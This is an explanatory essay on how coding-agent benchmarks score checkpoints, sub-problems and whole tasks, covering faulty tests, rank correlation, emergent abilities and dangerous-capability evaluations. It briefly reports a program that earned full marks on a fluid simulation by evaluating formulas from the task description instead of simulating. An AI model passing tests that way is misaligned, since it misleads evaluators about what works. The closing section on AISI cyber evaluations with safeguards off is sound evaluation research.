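On SlopCodeBench, one run by GPT 5.5 scored 14.8%, 28.1% or 66.8%, depending on which tests count, and finished none of the problems. The benchmark's 36 problems have three to eight checkpoints each, 196 in all. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers text searches of Python files, and later ones add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. The agent keeps its code from one checkpoint to the next but not the conversation, and it never sees the tests or their results. The tests run the program from outside, so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

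*SlopCodeBench* sorts its tests into four groups. Core tests check behaviour that the description states or shows. Error tests check how the program handles failures, and functionality tests cover the less obvious cases. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The three scores use different groups:

- The **strict** score counts a checkpoint only if every test passes.
- The **isolated** score ignores the regression tests.
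- The **core** score ignores everything except the core tests.

A checkpoint that passes under one rule also passes under every rule below it in the list, so subtraction shows what happened at GPT 5.5's 196 checkpoints.

| Result at the checkpoint | Checkpoints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every test passes | 29 | 14.8% |
| All new tests pass, but an old one fails | 26 | 13.3% |
| Core tests pass, but another new test fails | 76 | 38.8% |
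| A core test fails | 65 | 33.2% |

About three-quarters of the gap between the strict and core scores comes from failures on error handling and less obvious cases in the new work. The rest comes from failures on old tests alone.

The isolated score is easy to misread because the agent still builds on its own code rather than a reference start, so a faulty early feature can spoil a later one. The score also does not count any damage that new work does to old features. Orlanski, who leads the benchmark's development, describes a backup scheduler in which GPT-5.3 Codex required every schedule to have a destination, as the new checkpoint specified. Older schedules had no destination, so the change broke 28 earlier tests.

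### One early mistake

Another of Orlanski's examples, from an earlier version of the benchmark, shows how rerunning old tests lowers the strict score. In it, an agent builds a server that runs commands and returns their output. GPT-5.3 Codex failed 2 of 45 tests at the first checkpoint, 2 of 58 at the second, 3 of 103 at the third and 3 of 187 at the fifth. If the same tests failed each time, the agent met every new requirement at the second, fourth and fifth checkpoints and earns isolated credit for all three. It earns no strict credit at any of the five, because the two tests it failed at the first checkpoint also count at every later one. Opus 4.6 made a further mistake at the third checkpoint and failed ten tests both there and at the fifth, but its strict score is the same.

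This makes the strict score depend on the length of the problem. Suppose that an agent has a chance p of getting through each checkpoint without a mistake and never repairs one. Its expected strict score on a problem with n checkpoints is

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting the new work right at each checkpoint when all earlier work is correct. If a checkpoint counts as passed only when its new work and all earlier work are correct, the model passes an average of 51% of checkpoints in a three-checkpoint task and 27% in an eight-checkpoint task. If each checkpoint is scored only on its new work, and old faults don't make that work harder, the average is 70% at both lengths.

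In the real results, the isolated score also fell, from about 26% at the start of a problem to about 7% at the end, while the core score fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Neither score counts old tests, so rerunning them can't explain these drops. The later features may be harder, or the agents' own earlier code may have made them harder to add.

None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5's 29 strict passes came from 18 problems, an average of 1.6 per problem. Requiring every checkpoint to pass also means that a run that made a mistake but fixed it by the last checkpoint would fail, even though the user would end up with a working program.

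Newer models have raised the scores only a little. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard of 34 runs on its *SlopCode Bench* page, and each score has a different leader. GPT 6 Astra has the best strict score, 16.3%, passing three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5. GPT 5.6 Sol leads on the isolated score with 32.1%, and Opus 5.5 leads on the core score with 74.0%. The leaderboard ranks runs by isolated score and doesn't show how many problems each one completed.

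### Tests passed and libraries completed

Some benchmarks give credit for each test passed. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), an agent starts with an empty folder and a long description, and must write a complete Python library. The benchmark then runs the original library's tests on the agent's version. The main score is the share of tests passed, averaged over 104 libraries.

| Model | Mean share of tests passed | Libraries that passed every test |
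|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in Claude Code) | 40.2% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.0% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 22.7% | 3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 13.8% | 1 |

A score of 40.2% doesn't measure how much of the typical library was finished, because tests for the same library can fail together for one small reason, such as a misplaced file that prevents the tests from loading otherwise correct code. *NL2Repo-Bench* reports many failures of this kind. It also changed how the tests run, because a few loading errors could otherwise have given a whole library a score of zero. This change raises the mean by raising some libraries' scores, but it can't make an incomplete library count as complete.

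Mean scores have since risen sharply. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 75.3% for Claude Opus 5, 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.9% for Qwen3.8-Max, but not how many libraries were complete. It also reports that on similar library-building tasks made for training, Qwen3.8-Max earned full marks in 23.0% of attempts in the smallest-scope group and 13.4% in the largest-scope group. The tasks are different, but its 55.9% mean score probably also corresponds to a much smaller share of complete libraries.

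### Finer parts and longer tasks

Benchmark authors can change a sub-problem score just by dividing a task differently, even if the whole program stays broken. Suppose a model writes `read_readings` and `write_report` correctly but fails `monthly_median`, so the weather program doesn't work. The model has solved two of three sub-problems, or 67%. If the benchmark divides `write_report` into three easy functions, for the heading, the monthly lines and saving the file, the model solves four of five, or 80%. If it instead divides `monthly_median` into three functions and the model fails them all, the model solves two of five, or 40%.

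The share of tests passed has the same weakness, because some features are much easier to write tests for than others. In SlopCodeBench's circuit problem, the fourth checkpoint more than doubled the number of tests, from 203 to 428. At the end of that problem, GPT-5.3 Codex had the higher share, passing 554 of 557 tests while Opus 4.6 passed 553. But Opus 4.6 had the higher core score, passing all 17 core tests for the final feature while GPT-5.3 Codex passed 15. Both agents failed under the strict score.

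Averages also depend on whether each sub-problem or each task has equal weight. Suppose an agent passes all three parts of a short task and two of the eight parts of a long one. Weighting the parts equally gives 5 out of 11, or 45%. Averaging the two task scores, 100% and 25%, gives about 63%. The whole-task score is 50%, because the agent completed one of the two tasks. In SlopCodeBench, the six problems with eight checkpoints are a sixth of the problems but nearly a quarter of the checkpoints, while the three shortest are a twelfth of the problems and less than 5% of the checkpoints.

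The average over sub-problems is the better guide for someone who will send the agent requests in the same proportions as the benchmark. The average over tasks shows how much of a typical task the agent completes. Peng and colleagues add that a prediction of whole-task success should weight tasks in the same way as the observed rate, or the two will differ simply because of the weighting.

### Tests that reject correct code

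Faulty tests usually lower a whole-task score more than a sub-problem score. Suppose each task has ten sub-problems, each with its own test suite, and each suite has a 3% chance of rejecting correct code. A perfect model would score about 97% on sub-problems. If the faults are independent, it would score only 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, on whole tasks.

The loss is smaller when the faults are concentrated in a few tasks, as it is with a model's own failures. In SciCode, the faults were spread across 58 of the 65 problems.

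Rerunning old tests makes faulty tests more harmful, because under strict scoring one faulty test at the first checkpoint fails every later checkpoint. Even if only one test in a thousand were faulty, a problem with 557 tests would have a 43% chance of containing at least one faulty test.

Faulty tests could therefore be part of why no agent has completed a SlopCodeBench problem. The authors reviewed every problem and judged it solvable, but they describe no program that passes all the tests. They also expect agents to work out some unstated edge cases from the description. On the backup scheduler problem, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 both failed the same four tests of file-name patterns. These failures could come from a hard requirement or from tests that expect something the description doesn't determine.

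### How common are faulty tests?

Audits from 2026 found many faults in widely used coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one.

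The audit chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% applies only to those problems, not to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500.

SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, has similar faults. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an automated review judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The best pass rate was 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks by either count, so the top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a project whose developers had confused the operators "is one of" and "is not one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests, which reject a correct program.

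A separate audit by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, compared the tests' verdicts with those of an AI judge. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reported that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct code 24% of the time and accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and the judge can make mistakes, but the difference is large. If tasks had ten parts and the tests for each part rejected correct code 24% of the time, a perfect model would complete 6% of the tasks, compared with 90% if the rate were 1.1%.

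This calculation requires the share of correct code that the tests reject, but some audits instead report the share of rejected programs that were correct. The two can differ widely. Suppose an agent submits 100 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and the tests reject all the wrong ones and three of the correct ones. The tests have rejected 3% of the correct programs, but 3 of the 13 rejected programs, or 23%, were correct.

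*SWE-Duel* (2026) reports the share of failed repairs that were actually correct. Agents had to repair bugs that another agent had planted, and two of the paper's authors examined 50 failed repairs. The tests had wrongly rejected three correct repairs, or 6% of the sample (95% interval 2.1% to 16.2%). All three came from the same two tasks, which suggests that a few badly specified tasks can cause most of the false failures.

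Tests can also be too lenient. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its own tests, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. One of those two gave full marks for a fluid simulation to a 134-line program that evaluated formulas from the task description instead of simulating the fluid. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked project maintainers to review agents' code that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected much of it.

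Strict scoring over many parts offers some protection against lenient tests, although it also increases false failures. If each wrong part has an 8.5% chance of passing its tests, a task with two wrong parts passes less than 1% of the time, provided the errors are independent.

### Partial credit or strict scoring?

Partial credit is most useful when models rarely finish a whole task. No model in the *SlopCodeBench* paper completed a problem, but their core scores ranged from 28.1% to 67.3%. On NL2Repo-Bench, the difference between three and five complete libraries could easily be luck, while mean scores of 13.8% and 40.2% clearly separate a weak model from a stronger one. Separate scores also help locate failures. During a SlopCodeBench problem, the pass rate on error tests fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, while the rate on functionality tests fell by only five percentage points. *What Resolve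 Rate Hides* (2026) calls a final pass or fail a coarse signal and instead compares the order in which agents search, edit and test.

The case for strict scoring is that users need working software. A weather program that reads every file and formats every line correctly but computes the wrong medians would pass most of its tests and still be useless. Partial credit is also a poor measure of how much work remains, since a hundred tests may fail because of one misplaced file that takes a minute to move, and fixing a single failed test may require a new design.

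But strict scoring treats all failures alike, even though a user might accept a program that passes 554 of 557 tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a compromise. A solution passes if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on before accepting the code. It also gets a weighted score for wider quality, but that score is zero if it fails any essential criterion.

Scoring rules that reward more than correctness can change how models rank. On Senior SWE-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks by the basic standard and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that these rates fell to 15.9% and 29.1% when design quality also counted. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make programs faster, and the score depends on both correctness and speed-up. GPT-6.1 Terra produced correct programs for all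 32 tasks but scored 37.9%, while Kimi K3 was correct on only 28 and scored 42.5%.

The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Will the finished program do everything required? | Whole-task score |
| Will an update work without leaving anything broken? | Strict checkpoint score |
| Can the agent add a feature to its own code, whatever else is broken? | Isolated score |
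| Does the main behaviour work? | Core score |
| Is a weak model improving at all? | Core score or share of tests passed |

Peng and colleagues similarly distinguish deployment benchmarks, which measure whether the complete system succeeds under realistic conditions, from diagnostic benchmarks, which use controlled comparisons to explain why it fails.

### What to publish

A benchmark report should give both the sub-problem score and the whole-task score, with the counts behind them. "0 of 36 problems" is more informative than "0%" because the 95% interval for 0 of 36 reaches about 10%. The report should also state the number of parts in each task and the starting protocol, including whether the agent kept its conversation. For GPT 5.5 on SlopCodeBench, the report would give 0 of 36 problems solved and, out of 196 checkpoints, 29 strict, 55 isolated and 131 core passes. It would also state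 that each problem had three to eight checkpoints and that the agent carried over its own code between them, but not the conversation.

Peng and colleagues would add dependency depth, the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage depends on the one before. A hundred separate renames in a program have many parts but almost no depth. A database change can have only four parts but a depth of four, if it requires changing the database's structure, then the code that stores the data, then the interface, and finally the programs that use it.

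The most useful addition to a benchmark's report is a table of results for every sub-problem in every task. Readers can then count fully solved tasks, change the weights or leave out a faulty test without running the models again. The table should record new and old tests separately, because readers can't recover an isolated score from a list of strict passes and failures.

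## Do sub-problem scores rank models correctly and forecast their progress?

Sub-problem scores can rank models correctly even when they are far higher than the rates at which the models finish whole tasks. Suppose three models solve 90%, 80% and 70% of parts, and each model has the same chance of solving every part, independent of the others. They would finish about 35%, 11% and 3% of ten-part tasks. The order would be the same for tasks of any length, because raising two rates to the same power never reverses them. Reversals come from chance, or from differences that the average doesn't show, such as how a model's failures cluster or how well it combines parts.

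### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, used earlier for SciCode, measures agreement in order. Rank the models on both scores and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on sub-problems and 35%, 10%, 12%, 2% and 1% on whole tasks. Only the second and third models swap places, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9. The correlation would still be 0.9 if every whole-task score were divided by ten, so a high rank correlation is no evidence that sub-problem and whole-task scores are close in value.

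With few models, ρ is very unstable. Swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking lowers it by 0.5 with three models, but by only 0.01 with ten. Rankings are also unreliable when a benchmark has few whole tasks. If one model's true completion rate is 30% and another's is 20%, a benchmark with 20 tasks puts them in the wrong order 18% of the time and ties them another 11%. With 200 tasks, the wrong order occurs about 1% of the time. Rankings are also less reliable when the models are close in ability, because small errors can reorder them.

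### Predicting coding agents from base models

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had post-training, the further training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Post-training a coding agent is expensive, so developers want to know in advance which base model will justify the cost. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether performance on one part of an agent's work can predict this.

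Testing base models directly on whole tasks did not predict how their families would rank after post-training. Of six base models that attempted SWE-bench Verified, five solved nothing, mostly because they could not reliably write the commands that operate an agent's tools. After post-training, those five families solved between 38.8% and 80.6% of the tasks. The sixth base model, Qwen 3.5 35B, ranked first by solving 20.2%, but its family ranked fourth after post-training.

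Yu and colleagues therefore took successful runs by strong agents and replayed them, rerunning the tests to find the first step after which they passed. This is the decisive step. If an agent explores the weather program, reproduces the false zeros and then edits `read_readings` to skip blank days, the edit is the decisive step. The base model sees everything up to that point, so the set-up resembles a reference start for one late sub-problem. There are three probes, or small tests, at this step:

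- The likelihood probe measures how probable the base model finds the successful edit, in bits per byte of text. Fewer bits mean a higher probability.
- The multiple-choice probe offers four edits, one that passes the tests and three that fail them. Guessing would score 25%.
- The continuation probe lets the base model take over for up to three steps. A task counts if at least one of several attempts passes the tests.

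The table gives results for two of the probes on tasks from DeepSWE, although the probes were meant to predict a different benchmark. The continuation probe allowed 16 attempts.

| Model family | SWE-bench Verified after post-training | Continuation probe | Multiple-choice probe | SWE-bench Verified as a base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 41.7% | 50.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.0% | 33.3% | 44.2% | 0% |
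| Hy3 | 78.0% | 20.8% | 50.8% | – |
| Kimi K2 | 71.3% | 16.7% | 40.5% | – |
| Nemotron Ultra | 70.7% | 17.5% | 46.1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 38.8% | 20.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 60.5% | 10.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 57.6% | 9.2% | 35.6% | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | 52.0% | 6.7% | 34.8% | – |
| Nemotron Nano | 38.8% | 2.5% | 28.7% | 0% |

The probes rank the ten models in nearly the same order as their final scores after post-training, though the probe scores don't show how high those final scores will be. The rank correlation is 0.96 for the likelihood probe, 0.95 for the continuation probe and 0.87 for the multiple-choice probe. Tests of writing short functions did much worse on the same models, at 0.09 for MBPP and −0.39 for HumanEval. RepoBench, in which a model completes code using other files in the project, was the best of the ordinary coding benchmarks in this comparison,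 at 0.83.

Yu and colleagues suggest that MBPP fails partly because its scores are bunched between 67% and 86%. That can't be the whole explanation, since RepoBench scores span an even narrower range, from 73% to 83%. The sub-problem's requirements probably matter more.

### What ten models can show

The ten models come from only seven developers (three are Nemotron models and two are DeepSeek models), so they are not ten independent cases. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.87 would run from about 0.5 to 0.97. That is enough to conclude that the probes separate strong base models from weak ones in this group, but not which probe is best or whether all three beat RepoBench.

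The correlation also depends on the choice of tasks and settings. The multiple-choice probe's correlation was 0.61 with questions from SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified itself, the continuation probe's correlation was 0.99 with 16 attempts but 0.91 with 32, where the strongest models' scores were close together near the top.

A developer choosing among good candidates needs a probe that works within a narrow range of scores, and the two probes differ there. Among the five families that scored above 70% after post-training, the multiple-choice probe's correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.30. The continuation probe's correlation still reaches 0.9, though with five models that means two neighboring models are ranked in the wrong order.

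A high correlation is also weak evidence of what a test measures, because strong models tend to do well on most tests. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 software questions from APTBench, an older test of base models, and found 43% of them defective. APTBench's overall software score still had a rank correlation of 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified, and one of its word-overlap measures, on Chinese-language research questions, reached 0.99.

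Developers post-train their models differently, which could also have affected the ranking. To remove these differences, the researchers gave three of the base models identical further training. The resulting SWE-bench Verified scores ranked the models in the same order as the public scores, and all three probes matched that order on SWE-Bench Pro tasks. However, a random ranking of three models would match one time in six, and on DeepSWE tasks two of the probes each put a pair of models in the wrong order.

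### How small gains on parts add up

Forecasting progress also requires some idea of how the whole-task score responds when the parts improve. With equal, independent parts, it responds very unevenly.

| Success per part | Ten-part tasks | Twenty-part tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

If a model's success rate on each part rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on whole tasks rises from 35% to 60% for ten-part tasks and from 12% to 36% for twenty-part tasks. A rise from 50% to 55% per part would increase success on ten-part tasks only from 0.1% to 0.25%, a difference few benchmarks could detect.

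Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step by only half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the length of task a model can complete with 50% probability, from 69 steps to 138. This length is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain why task horizons can grow exponentially while accuracy per step slowly approaches 100%. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals.

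Sub-problem scores also stop being useful for ranking models when they are near their maximum. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns.

The table assumes that all parts improve together. If nine parts rise from 90% to 95% while the tenth stays at 20%, whole-task success rises only from 8% to 13%, and it can't pass 20% until the tenth part improves. An average over the ten parts would show steady progress and hide how much the tenth part limits whole-task success.

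Whole-task scores can also rise when success on the parts stays the same. When Shin and colleagues trained their small model on progressively longer pipelines of Bash commands, accuracy on six-command pipelines rose by 21 points between the first and third rounds. Accuracy rose even on longer pipelines for which the model could already write every command separately. At least some of the gain therefore came from combining commands better, which a forecast based only on the separate commands would have missed.

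### Are sudden jumps only a product of scoring?

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring could create such jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts only if all are correct. If the chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the score is roughly p^L, which stays near zero until p is high and then climbs steeply. The twenty-part column above shows this pattern. Small test sets make the jump look sharper, since a model that succeeds once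 in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring rule, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

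Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that real jumps are impossible. Critics have questioned how they looked for them. Their survey of BIG-Bench used a score that divides the total improvement by the typical change from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, which is below the threshold for a jump despite the rise from 20% to 90%.

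Stronger replies use measures without a pass mark. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, their average error in predicting text. On MMLU, a four-option exam, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The probability that the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same threshold. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better answers.

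Each of these questions has a single answer, so errors compounding over the tokens of a long answer can't explain the threshold. Answering may still require several pieces of knowledge at once, in which case the compounding happens inside the model and sub-problem scores don't measure it. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, that models learn many small skills and can do a task once they have all the skills it requires.

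There is also evidence that models can acquire single skills abruptly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared repeated training runs of small models on addition. The runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, even under a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps.

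The scoring argument is a good reason to track sub-problems in coding benchmarks, because sub-problem scores can improve long before any whole program works. The jump in whole-task success is still real for the user, who goes from having no working program to having one. But smooth sub-problem scores do not guarantee smooth progress if the model still lacks a necessary skill or suddenly gets better at combining the skills it has.

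### From components to a dangerous capability

Developers and governments test whether models can do dangerous things, partly to decide what safeguards to use. Complete tasks are expensive to build, so evaluators often test component skills instead. Passing every component test doesn't show that a model can do the whole task, for the same reasons that a model can write three correct functions and still not deliver a weather program.

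The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured both sub-problem and whole-task success in computer security. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that test separate skills. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Treating every step as an expert task would predict a completion rate of 0.73³², or 0.004%. That is far too low, because not every step is as hard as an expert task and the model could retry. The true completion rate is still uncertain, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%.

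Models can also rank differently on component tasks than on complete tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of separate skills but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated attack. AISI gives such simulations less weight because it has few of them.

In a related result from a medical-style trial of people using AI, a lead on intermediate steps did not turn into a detectable lead on the whole task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but only 4 of its 77 members completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Nine completions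 are too few to rule out a substantial benefit or harm, and the models are now old.

Failure on a component shows that a model can't do the whole task only if the component is necessary and the test brought out what the model can do. A model that can't write a median function from scratch can still produce the weather report by calling Python's built-in median function from the standard library. Evaluators therefore have to ask whether a tool, another method or a human helper could replace the missing skill.

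Poor elicitation, or failing to bring out a model's full ability, can look exactly like incapacity. When Yu and colleagues supplied the opening characters of a command, the share of one base model's outputs that contained a usable action rose from 27% to 50%. In another case, a model scored zero because an overloaded server silently dropped requests, then scored 34.7% on a clean rerun. Refusals can also hide ability, so testing with safeguards switched off helps show what a model can do. AISI reported in December 2026 that, with safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, AISI's most difficult simulated attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

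Failure on a whole task doesn't show which part of it the model can't do. Mythos Preview initially failed a second AISI simulation, of industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

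Even with good elicitation, a model that scores zero may still succeed occasionally, and that may be enough for someone who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will score zero in 12% of 20-trial evaluations. A user who makes 20 independent attempts with that model has an 88% chance of at least one success.
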